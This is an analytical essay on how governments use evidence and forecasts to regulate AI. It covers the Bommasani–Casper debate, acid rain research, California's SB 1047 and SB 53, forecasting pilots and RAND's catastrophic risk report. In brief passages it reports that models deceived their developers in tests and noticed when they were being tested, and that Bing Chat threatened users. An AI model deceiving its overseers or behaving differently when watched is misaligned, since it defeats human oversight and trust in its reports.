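AI researchers disagree about how much a government should know before it regulates. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before committing heavily to a response. They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines.

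The case for waiting is that a government may write a better rule later, whereas a badly aimed one costs money without making anyone safer and may persuade the public that someone has dealt with the problem. Several AI laws and proposals apply only to models that took a great deal of computing power or money to train. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can also build influential and potentially dangerous models, and that a threshold can soon be out of date because training methods change so fast.

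Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting may not produce the evidence. AI companies know the most about their own systems and choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents might later help someone sue them. If the companies hold the evidence and have no duty to share it, the government may wait and learn very little, unlike in the safeguard example, where the study always gives the right answer.

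Some harms also leave no evidence until it is too late. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this good record had made engineers less attentive to warnings. Other harms are hard to measure. A company can easily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but subtler prejudice in the model's choice of words often remains. Officials who respond only to well-documented risks will therefore consistently neglect some kinds of risk.

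Their most serious charge is that industries have used calls for evidence to stall. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that the government should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and Fred Singer, who argued in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". They print both quotations beside a passage from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed an AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. S. J. Green, a research chief at British American Tobacco who had helped run such a campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

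Bommasani, Singer and colleagues describe the same two cases in more detail. In 1954, a study by the American Cancer Society found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger. The companies stressed the uncertainty in public, and the first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet. In the oil industry, a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980, the Institute published a booklet that played down the climate risk, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that warming could halt economic growth.

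These cases show that calls for research can be a delaying tactic, but they are weaker evidence that this is happening with AI. The tobacco and oil companies were hiding or disputing evidence that already existed, while the evidence that people might lose control of AI is still partial, and many experts who disagree about it have nothing to hide. Casper and colleagues also picked dangers that turned out to be real, and measuring how often waiting is a mistake would require counting false alarms too. People can also use the same words for different reasons, so the guessing game is weak evidence of motive.

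Casper and colleagues add that *A Path* didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect. The five included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the AI company World Labs. These undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the article more critically, but they don't weaken its argument about badly aimed rules.

The two camps disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a company may do with its AI systems, from process rules, which govern how it works, for example by requiring it to assess risks and report accidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with a process rule, because process rules are cheap and produce the missing information. This fits the safeguard example. A developer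 may never recover the market it loses to a ban on releasing its model, so the government should be slower to impose a ban before studying the risk further. If the danger proves small, a reporting duty will have wasted only some paperwork.

Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures and checked which ones seven governments had adopted by February 2025. The European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each. Casper and colleagues may understate the burden of these measures. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues note that disclosure can expose security weaknesses and trade secrets, and that in the United States a company can challenge a reporting duty as compelled speech. But they think careful drafting can avoid most of these problems, and they also favour what they call evidence-generating policy.

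Both sides can also quote the International AI Safety Report on the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The term describes the problem fairly but doesn't settle which error a government should prefer. That depends on how fast the benefit of acting disappears and how much of the cost a government could recover, and both vary by rule.

### Ten years of research on acid rain

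Casper and colleagues count acid rain among the dangers that industry denied in order to delay regulation. The US government itself ordered the research on acid rain. According to the National Academies, President Jimmy Carter recommended a ten-year programme in August 1979, and Congress authorised it in June 1980. The programme, called the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), cost about $500 million.

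When NAPAP's main findings came out, Reason's *No Pap* (1990) observed that they partly supported both sides. Pollution from burning fossil fuels caused most of the acidification of lakes and streams in the eastern United States, which industry had denied. But only 4% of the lakes in the sample were acidic, and the researchers found no evidence of harm to crops, which undercut some environmentalists' claims. As useful research often does, NAPAP confirmed the cause and lowered the estimate of some of the damage.

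The research was less useful for deciding what to do. After ten years, Congress knew much more about lakes than about whether a given cut in pollution was worth the cost. In *NAPAP*, Milton Russell of the University of Tennessee called the programme's output an "unprecedented body of scientific research" but considered the effort only partly successful. *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*, an evaluation of the final assessment, found important gaps in the costs and benefits that mattered most for policy.

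Congress acted despite those gaps. J. Laurence Kulp, the programme's former research director, wrote in early 1990 that legislators were already debating several bills, the most prominent of them President George H. W. Bush's. The bills would cut sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power plants by about half, or 10 million tons a year. Kulp put the cost at tens of billions of dollars. The controls became law later that year. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* treats the law as the programme's legacy, but Congress was debating the bills before the research was complete, so the final results can't have put controls on the agenda, though earlier findings may have helped.

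The Edison Electric Institute, an industry group, expected pollution controls to cost electricity companies up to $4.5 billion a year, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2010), which campaigns for such controls. At that rate, NAPAP's entire ten-year budget would have paid for about six weeks of controls. Delay therefore did harm mainly by postponing the cut in pollution, and the money spent on research mattered much less.

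The high predictions were wrong. A later NAPAP report, which the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health* summarises, concluded that the controls had far exceeded their targets at a fraction of the predicted cost. The law let power companies trade permits to pollute, so its cost depended on how they responded to a system new to the Clean Air Act. Another decade of studying lakes would not have revealed how they would respond. Congress seems to have learned from this, because when it renewed NAPAP in 1990, it asked for the costs, benefits and effectiveness of the new controls, as the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program explains.

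Whether the research was a delaying tactic depends on the year. When Carter asked for it in 1979, scientists knew little about the problem, so a large study was reasonable. But its ten-year timetable also gave opponents of controls, including those who had no part in ordering the study, a respectable reason to wait until 1990. In terms of the safeguard example, the government could have bought a smaller or more flexible safeguard early and learned its real cost while the scientists worked.

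### California rejects one AI bill and passes another

California took much less time. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 to prevent AI from causing catastrophes such as mass deaths. Bustamante records that Wiener narrowed it in August after advice from industry, and that both houses then passed it by wide margins. The bill would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to take safety precautions before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire independent auditors.

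Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of how their abilities were developing.

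That same day Newsom asked three experts to lead the study. They were Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His office promised that he would work with legislators on the issue in their next session (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Fortune (2024) noted that Li had been a vocal opponent of the bill and that her company had raised $230 million. Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity, but his office said he looked forward to working with the group.

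The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and issued its final report on 17 June. Bommasani was one of the report's two lead writers, and five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path* worked on it. The group gave no probability of catastrophe and took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose their safety practices, outsiders assess the risks, the law protects whistleblowers, and developers report serious incidents.

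They also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Researchers had caught models deceiving their developers in tests and noticing when they were being tested. Most of this came from documents that the companies would have published anyway, so waiting a few months informed California as much as appointing a panel did.

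Within three weeks of the final report, Wiener rewrote Senate Bill 53, which was already before the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a July hearing, proposed further amendments to match the group's advice, including independent audits from 2030. Legislators had removed the audits by September. In a second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee said they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They had also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

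| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group's advice | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable; developer must be able to shut the model down | Disclose risks and safeguards | Large developers publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Outside checks | Annual independent audits | Independent risk assessment | None required; large developers disclose any they use |
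| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Developers must report; users may | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report |
| Fines | Up to 10% of the cost of computing used in training, then 30% | No amount | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Who is covered | Models that took over 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train | Don't rely on company size, or on computing power alone | Models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for companies with revenue over $500 million |
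| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Thresholds that officials can update | Existing agencies; yearly advice on updating the definitions |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the audits among the most controversial parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum first fine under SB 1047 would have been about $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53. However, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, those fines would have applied only where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. A company can break SB 53 just by failing to publish a document.

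SB 53 also added a way for the public to report incidents and a requirement that large developers regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The committee linked that requirement to the working group's warning that models may be dangerous before release. By a rough count, the law requires some version of seven of the 15 evidence-seeking measures that Casper and colleagues wanted, but not independent risk assessment.

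Newsom probably wanted more than delay. He could have vetoed the bill without appointing anyone, but he appointed experts, promised to return to the subject the next year, published their findings, and signed the bill that followed. His veto may have delayed regulation by a year, much less than the decade that Americans waited for controls on acid rain.

Learning explains some of these changes. The group's ideas about incident reports and internal use appear in the law, and moving from a ban to disclosure fits Casper and colleagues' own argument about what to do while evidence is weak. But the audits would also have produced evidence, and the legislature dropped them because of opposition, not because of anything the group had found. The rules also became looser during a year in which the evidence of danger grew. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but he then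 signed a law that defines its models by computing power and applies its main duties only to the richest companies.

The record fits the legitimacy motive best. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called the report a "roadmap" and presented the law as building on it. Anthropic cited the working group when it supported the bill. Three business associations cited it when they asked for changes, and quoted its warning against thresholds based on company size. They could all draw on the report without agreeing on what to do, and industry could not easily dismiss a report whose leaders included a critic of SB 1047. This evidence comes from public statements, which can't show what Newsom privately intended. The report also may not have been necessary, since Wiener had already shown in August 2024 that he would narrow a bill to get it passed.

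Delaying the surviving rules by a year probably did little harm. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did. The loss of other rules may have done more harm. Without audits, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out shortly before the bill passed, catching a company that breaks its own safety promises would depend almost entirely on an employee speaking up.

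## How the motives can be told apart

A governor could have appointed Newsom's three experts to learn from them, to get expert backing or to gain a year's delay. To tell these motives apart, an observer has to look for actions that would differ depending on the motive.

### What each motive predicts

The predictions below follow from how each motive works. They are tendencies, and an official with several motives will show a mixture.

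| Feature of the commission | Decision value | Comfort | Legitimacy | Blame avoidance | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the official name a choice and a threshold beforehand? | Yes | No reason to | Perhaps the choice, rarely the threshold | Avoids a threshold | No, because crossing it would end the wait |
| When must the estimate arrive? | In time to act | As soon as possible | Before the announcement, even if the official has already chosen | Before anything goes wrong | As late as looks respectable |
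| Is it wanted if it must stay private? | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the official can reveal it later | Only if the request is public |
| Is it wanted once no decision remains? | No | Yes | Yes, if critics still attack the decision | Only if it is likely to reassure | No |
| Precise number or relevant one? | Relevant, even if rough | Precise | Whichever looks more expert | Prefers a careful procedure to any number | A broad question that takes years |
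| Reaction to an unwelcome result | Changes course if it crosses the threshold | Looks away or asks someone else | Quotes it selectively or finds another panel | Acts on it visibly or keeps it quiet | Asks for more research |
| Does anyone score the forecast later? | Yes, if similar decisions will follow | Little interest | Only if the forecaster should do well | Resists it | Little interest |

The rows on privacy and on closed decisions separate the motives best. If a minister is offered an estimate on condition that nobody else ever learns of it, one who wants to choose better should still take it, because the formula for decision value has no term for who else reads the estimate. A minister who wants comfort should take it too, but one who wants legitimacy has no use for it. The test works best for choices a minister can make alone. If Parliament has to approve the safeguard, the minister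 can't use a secret estimate to win the vote, so secrecy lowers its decision value too.

Once a decision is final, an estimate can no longer improve it. A minister who wants comfort would still want to know the estimate, and one who wants legitimacy would still want to publish it. An official who asks for a secret estimate after the decision is final is therefore probably seeking comfort or just curious. The exception is a recurring decision, because an estimate that comes too late for this year's budget may still inform next year's.

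The easiest way to spot delay is to offer a quicker answer. An official who wants to decide should welcome a rough estimate next month if it is good enough to act on, while one who is stalling will insist on the thorough version in three years. But an official can also have honest reasons to refuse the rough estimate. In the safeguard example, a study that is right less than 64% of the time has no value.

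The choice between a precise number and a relevant one is harder to interpret, because forecasters often make it for their clients. mwstory explains in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that a tournament needs questions with indisputable answers, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a given date. The client wants to know how worried to be about North Korea, but may end up with the missile question simply because they commissioned a tournament.

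Wanting a number isn't suspicious in itself. Most of the policy experts interviewed for *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) preferred percentages to words, and one asked for figures rounded to the nearest five so as not to overstate their precision. That sounds like someone who plans to use them. Insisting on a number after hearing that it would be meaningless is more suspicious. A former market analyst, commenting on *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, recalls that clients lost interest when a forecaster refused to name a single figure because the reasonable range ran from one to ten thousand. The analyst thinks that some big, expensive forecasts are mostly cover for a conclusion the client has already reached.

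Whether officials later score a forecast is a useful sign of their motive only where scoring is possible. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) looks back at the British government's official economic and fiscal forecasts for 2024–25, and at scenarios from July 2020. That makes sense for a body that will forecast the same things again next year. Nobody can score a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2050 in time to help the official who ordered it, so the lack of a score doesn't indicate the motive. But if a ministry pays for a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do by next December and never checks it, accuracy probably wasn't its main concern.

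### Why an unchanged policy proves little

Whether the government acted differently after getting the estimate is a poor test of why it asked, because good information often confirms the existing plan. In the safeguard example, there is a one-in-four chance that the risk is above the 4% threshold, so an official who cares only about choosing well and has a perfect study will still keep the existing policy three times in four.

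Compare an official who wants only legitimacy and will keep the policy whatever the study finds. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence under one explanation divided by the chance of seeing it under the other:

P(unchanged | legitimacy) / P(unchanged | decision value) = 1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33

An observer multiplies the odds by this ratio. If they started out thinking the two motives equally likely, they should move to odds of 1.33 to 1, a 57% chance that the official wanted legitimacy. Reaching 95% would take eleven separate commissions from the same official, all of which left policy unchanged.

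Inertia weakens the evidence further. American cities often failed to adopt letters that had worked in their own trials. Suppose an official who wants to choose well gets a change adopted only half the time when a study supports one. Policy then stays the same in 87.5% of cases, the ratio falls to 1.14, and the observer's estimate rises from 50% to 53%.

A changed policy can also mislead, because a minister who had settled on the safeguard before commissioning the estimate will buy it whatever the finding. An official who wants to make a better decision will buy it after a high estimate but not after a low one. Observers can therefore learn much more by looking only at cases where the estimate crossed a threshold that the official had named in advance. Suppose an official who wants to choose well acts in 90% of such cases, and one who wants backing for the existing policy acts in 10%. The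 second official is then nine times as likely to do nothing, so an observer who started at even odds and saw no action should be 90% confident that the official wanted backing. These percentages are invented, but the test is stronger because it leaves out cases in which both officials would have done the same thing.

Such cases may be rare, since many officials name no threshold. Otherwise, one can ask what they would have done if the answer had been different. *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a case where this question is crucial. Colombia had suspended the aerial spraying of coca, the plant used to make cocaine, in May 2015. A bureau of the US State Department had to decide how much to spend on destroying the crop by hand and how much to hold back in case spraying resumed. Superforecasters judged that Colombia was unlikely to resume before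 August 2018. The bureau already thought so, and its plans didn't change.

Richard Glenn, who directed the bureau's programmes in the region, told CNAS that if the forecast had shown a high chance of spraying, the bureau would probably have spent less on manual eradication or chosen shorter programmes. It had the flexibility to move the money. An observer who checked only the outcome would have missed this and concluded that the forecast was useless or decorative. Glenn's answer fits well with decision value as the motive, although he gave it afterwards, when it didn't commit him to anything.

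But the bureau hadn't worked out a threshold. Its officials could compare the costs of their options, but much of the benefit was political or depended on an illegal trade that nobody could observe well. Honest officials may often be in this position with AI. So a missing threshold is only weak evidence that someone doesn't want to make a decision, even though a named one is good evidence that they do.

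### What forecasting pilots recorded

Several governments have tried forecasting, and their experience is the closest thing to a field test of the motives. Most of it concerns subjects other than AI, and the records contain much better information on how many forecasts were made than on what anyone did with them.

Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, for example, is an internal government forecasting tournament that attracted 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries in its first year, about 200 of them regulars, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Ciocca and colleagues count 19,000 forecasts by November 2021 and present the platform as a possible model for the United States. Those figures show that civil servants at least tried forecasting, but not that any minister used a forecast, and Arc Digital's *Superforecasters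 in the Cosmic Bazaar* notes that the results aren't public. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, by a former Treasury adviser who now runs a forecasting centre, reports that Britain has since closed its internal forecasting market, apparently a reference to Cosmic Bazaar. When the adviser asked dozens of policy officials about forecasting platforms and reports, most laughed and said they had no time to read them.

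American intelligence agencies ran a similar platform from 2010 to 2020, on which staff traded points on future events. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that it collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and that these were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one insider estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited the platform.

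To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the platform or a related project. Sixty percent cited bureaucratic politics, including analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts, and 56% cited a lack of interest, mainly among decision-makers. One said that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Both figures usually fall on the same side of a threshold like the one in the safeguard example. Another thought mid-level managers might fear a system that recorded their mistakes, which is the reaction to scoring we would expect from people avoiding blame.

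These interviews give more direct evidence of officials' reasons than the participation figures do, but they explain why people ignored forecasts rather than why anyone orders them. The researchers mainly wanted to know how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, and they mostly recruited people with earlier connections to such projects. Many interviewees believed that one senior "champion" who asked for the forecasts would change everyone's behaviour. If they are right, much of the demand below that person would come from wanting to please the boss, which would be easy to mistake for an interest in the odds.

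In the Czech pilot, the Prague think tank Czech Priorities put 54 questions to an online crowd of forecasters between October 2022 and March 2023. It developed nearly all of them with 16 public institutions and ministerial departments. Its *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* estimates that only about a quarter of promising contacts stay with such a process to the end. A handful of partners had acted on the results. One case concerned the redesign of debt relief in a country where about 6% of people have debts in arrears. In another, Slovakia's finance ministry had asked for the odds of unusual economic outcomes to check its own judgement. Other partners said they had used the forecasts in their policymaking, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of it.

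*Forecasting in the Czech public administration*, an earlier write-up by the think tank Czech Priorities, provides a rough test of the table's top row. Partners who chose a topic because it would be generally useful, or would support their arguments, usually didn't act on the forecast. Czech Priorities advises other forecasters to attach predictions to work already under way. The finding is what one would expect if naming a choice beforehand distinguishes requests meant to improve a decision from requests made for other reasons. However, Czech Priorities was judging its own clients and gives no count for either group.

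The same write-up also describes a need for legitimacy. Adding the names of respected experts to a report probably did little to increase the partners' own trust in it, but when partners passed the report on, they needed the names to persuade colleagues who didn't know about forecasting.

The most persuasive Czech example of forecasts helping decisions came from outside the tournament's usual routine. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the forecasters quickly produced an estimate that became two scenarios, one with 300,000 refugees arriving and one with 500,000. Widely circulated figures at the time were in the tens of thousands, and over 430,000 had arrived by the end of the year. Several ministries used a study built on the scenarios to plan housing, schooling and jobs. Czech Priorities can't show what the ministries would have planned without the estimate, but it was early, surprising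 and relevant to decisions they had to make.

For AI, the available accounts come mainly from those who supply the forecasts. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute writes that its research has informed AI companies' safety policies and that it has advised senior American security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. In the chief executive's experience, conditional forecasts, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, often help decision-makers most. This suggests that policymakers want estimates to make better decisions. The chief executive also writes that forecasts from ordinary online platforms are hard to cite in government reports because they don't come from the kinds of experts policymakers rely on, which suggests that policymakers also want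 legitimacy.

The chief executive was replying to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, which criticizes forecasters for starting with their tool and then looking for a problem. The same criticism weakens the pilots as evidence. In the Czech case, the think tank approached the ministries, so the low take-up shows how officials treat an estimate they are offered. Officials who commission an estimate may treat it differently.

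### An experiment that could separate the motives

In the pilots, secrecy, timing and authorship either varied together or didn't vary. An experiment could vary each one separately. Researchers would recruit officials who deal with AI or similar risks and ask each for a list of real decisions within their own authority, some still open and some permanently closed. They would then repeatedly offer each official two estimates relevant to one of those decisions, and the official could choose either one or neither.

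All the estimates would come from forecasters with equally good records, but they would differ at random in three ways. The official might hear the result in a conversation that leaves no record, receive it in a file that investigators could later open, or see it published. It might arrive before the decision is due or three months later, with permission to postpone the decision until then. And it might or might not carry a famous scientist's name. Researchers can't randomly assign whether a decision is open, because they don't control ministers' decisions, but they can choose at random which item on the official's list to ask about.

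An official who wants to choose well should take the early estimate while the decision is open, care little whether it is secret or carries a famous name, and turn down any estimate that costs something once the decision is closed. One who wants comfort should still take an estimate after the decision is closed, even if it costs something. One who wants legitimacy should prefer a published estimate with a famous name, even though the name adds no accuracy. One who wants protection from blame should prefer a written estimate on file if they could act on a high estimate, and a conversation if they couldn't. The later estimate is no more accurate than the early one, so only an official who wants delay should prefer it.

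An estimate has to fit the time officials have. Swift Centre's *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes the typical policy official as having 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. An estimate that arrived early but took an afternoon to read would fail for reasons unrelated to the motive for requesting it.

If half of the officials choose a private estimate, the researchers would need about 93 officials in each of two groups to detect a rise to 70% when they change one feature. This assumes the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. But the most useful predictions concern combinations of features. To find out whether secrecy matters 20 percentage points more for closed decisions than for open ones, the researchers would need about 196 answers in each of four groups, or roughly 785 in all.

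That is about as many officials as took part in the Brazilian bidding experiment, but far fewer people work on AI policy than run Brazilian towns. If each official made eight choices, 100 officials would in principle supply enough answers, but 200 to 300 would be safer because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, and someone who notices the pattern may start answering for consistency. Repeated choices are still useful because they can show whether officials have different motives. If half want legitimacy and half want to choose well, the average will suggest that everyone wants both a little, and only several answers from each person can reveal the two groups.

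The choices also have to cost something. The researchers could give each department a £10,000 credit to spend on any outside research, instead of the lottery tickets used in Brazil, and an AI estimate would use up some or all of it. If the study included 300 officials and the researchers carried out one choice for one official in twenty, they would pay for 15 real commissions, at a total cost of up to £150,000. The estimates would have to come from small panels, since mwstory puts the cost of an internal tournament or prediction market at six figures or more.

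These stakes are still much smaller than those of a public inquiry, so the experiment would probably understate how much officials want to avoid blame. Officials might also doubt that an unrecorded conversation would stay unrecorded. At a minimum, publication would have to be real, with the official's name attached.

### Mixed motives, and officials who know the test

Few officials will fit only one column of the table. The State Department bureau had money to allocate, but also needed an account of its Colombian programme that it could defend to the White House and Congress. It may be impossible to say which motive was the real one, so it is more useful to ask how much of the demand would disappear if one were absent.

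Suppose an official would pay £8,000 for a published estimate before a decision, £5,000 if the estimate had to stay private, and £1,000 if it had to stay private and the decision had already been made. Roughly £3,000 of the £8,000 is then for being able to show the estimate to others, £4,000 for its use in the decision, and £1,000 for comfort or curiosity. The split is approximate because the motives can interact. For example, an official may want the estimate published because that will help get the right decision through Parliament.

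Once officials know that a test is being used, those with other motives can learn to pass it. Suppose 80% of officials who want to choose well name a threshold beforehand, and only 20% of the others do. Naming a threshold then has a likelihood ratio of four in favour of wanting to choose well, which raises an observer's probability of that motive from 50% to 80%. If auditors begin to praise thresholds and 70% of the others learn to name one, the ratio falls to 1.14 and the observer's probability rises only to 53%. Some of the American intelligence professionals expected the same problem with compulsory forecasts. Samotin and colleagues found that 60% of them favoured making analysts mention the crowd's forecasts and explain any disagreement, but one warned that a rule would "incentivize checking a box".

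The easiest way to fake a threshold for action is to set it higher than any estimate will reach. A minister who expects the experts to say 5% can promise to act at 30%. An auditor could ask how the minister calculated the 30%, though a minister may honestly choose a high threshold if the safeguard is expensive or weak. A commitment is harder to fake if it takes effect automatically, for example if the treasury releases money once the estimate reaches the threshold.

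The written record has a bias that is harder to correct. An official who commissions an estimate for legitimacy will cite it in public, since that is its purpose. An official who uses one to make a confidential security decision may leave no public trace, and nobody records in the minutes that they hope a study will last until after the election. Counting citations will therefore tend to overstate legitimacy and understate both decision value and delay. Suppliers' assurances that their estimates had secret influence can't correct this, because suppliers have an interest in claiming it. Officials could instead write down, before they see an estimate, what they would do if it were low, medium or high, and leave the note with an auditor until the decision has been made.

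## Three official commissions put to the tests

Officials rarely leave a confidential record of why they commissioned something, so an observer usually has to infer the reason from what they asked for, when they wanted it and what they did in the meantime. Three commissions are documented well enough to try this. In 2022 the US Congress demanded estimates of the likelihood of global catastrophes, and in 2025 it created a Pentagon committee to study where AI is heading. In June 2026 British officials published five scenarios for AI in 2030.

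### The law that asked for likelihoods

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of risks that could set civilisation back or end it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, their report must include "expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk in the next 30 years", with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. The report must also give these separate estimates for the most worrying individual threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible".

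Congress's examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war and "emerging technologies", but don't mention AI by name. The officials who ordered the assessment took "emerging technologies" to mean AI. They gave the work to RAND, a research organisation that runs a policy centre for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six threats, and its summary has much firmer figures for some than for others.

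| Threat | Likelihood in RAND's summary | Ways to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One very large eruption about every 15,000 years | None that is credible |
| Asteroid or comet big enough for global devastation | One about every 10 million years | Experimental methods of deflection |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Lower tensions; fewer and weaker weapons |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Safer systems; a pause in development; human oversight |

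Over the 30 years that Congress asked about, the supervolcano figure works out to about 0.2% and the asteroid figure to about three in a million. RAND could give such figures because rocks preserve a record of past eruptions and impacts. But since nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano, estimating its likelihood can only help with decisions about measures such as warnings and evacuation. Governments have several ways to reduce AI risk, but the summary has no figure to help them decide how much to spend on doing so.

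Congress's proviso allows a figure for AI alone to be left out, but it doesn't cover the 30-year total. That total has to include AI, so an assessor who can't estimate the risk from AI can't honestly give one. The summary gives no total and concludes only that the overall risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade.

In a passage headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities", Willis and colleagues explain that evidence is lacking because AI has never caused a catastrophe on this scale. They doubt that formal methods of getting probabilities from experts would work for a risk so new, and for threats like this they would have low confidence in probabilities "derived from any source for the foreseeable future". They also think comparing such different dangers by likelihood would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they describe how each threat could unfold and where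 someone could intervene, an approach researchers call storylines.

The point about evidence is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about reference classes, and it is a good reason not to give a single number. It doesn't explain why the summary gives a range for nuclear war but none for AI. Willis and colleagues think the true probability of nuclear war is unknowable too, and the range for it is wide, from negligible to over 80%. A similar range for AI would at least have shown Congress how far experts disagreed. Lohn's later proposal to report Belief and Plausibility would also suit a risk that people know so little about.

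Their objection to comparison is less convincing. Congress has to divide money among these threats, so it will compare them somehow. Willis and colleagues themselves cite research showing that people tend to demand more regulation of hazards they dread. Without estimates of likelihood, dread may have more influence on the budget.

### A plan that didn't depend on the estimates

In the same Act, Congress ordered a strategy for keeping people alive after a catastrophe (U.S. Code, section 824). FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security must add an annex to the federal emergency plans. The planners must assume that power, water and transport have failed, state governments have largely stopped working, and the armed forces are too busy to help much. Congress didn't make any of this depend on the likelihoods, so the agencies would have to write the same strategy whether the experts put the 30-year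 risk at 0.01% or 20%.

The assessment therefore has no decision value for the one large choice Congress named, because Congress had already made it. The estimates could still inform other choices, such as which threat to study first. Congress also asked what limited the assessment and how to improve it, which suggests that at least some of the Act's drafters wanted to learn from it.

Planning without likelihoods makes sense here, because people without electricity need food and water whether an AI system, a war or a solar storm cut it off. Willis and colleagues warn that AI could destabilise critical infrastructure, yet RAND's table of possible measures marks response and recovery for AI as "not applicable, given the uncertainty about potential pathways and outcomes". They advise developing plans once an assessment has adequate evidence, which for AI would mean waiting a long time. Congress's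 approach seems better for stockpiles and emergency supplies, though it wouldn't work for measures aimed at AI itself, such as a pause in development.

Congress ordered the strategy and the assessment together, so it evidently wasn't using the assessment to delay the strategy. But its deadlines leave the agencies plenty of room for delay. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. Congress set no date for the annex, so the later deadlines would never arrive if the annex were never finished. The assessment was due on 23 December 2023, but RAND's version came out in 2024.

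The next assessment isn't due until ten years after the first. That interval is reasonable for volcanoes, but AI may change completely in a decade. *Global Existential Risks*, an essay by the science and policy writer Roger Pielke, appeared within two weeks of RAND's assessment and recommended updating it every year or two. Whatever Congress had intended the assessment for, Pielke spent most of the essay using it as respected support for his argument that climate change is not an existential risk. He stressed that RAND had worked far from the reach of political appointees.

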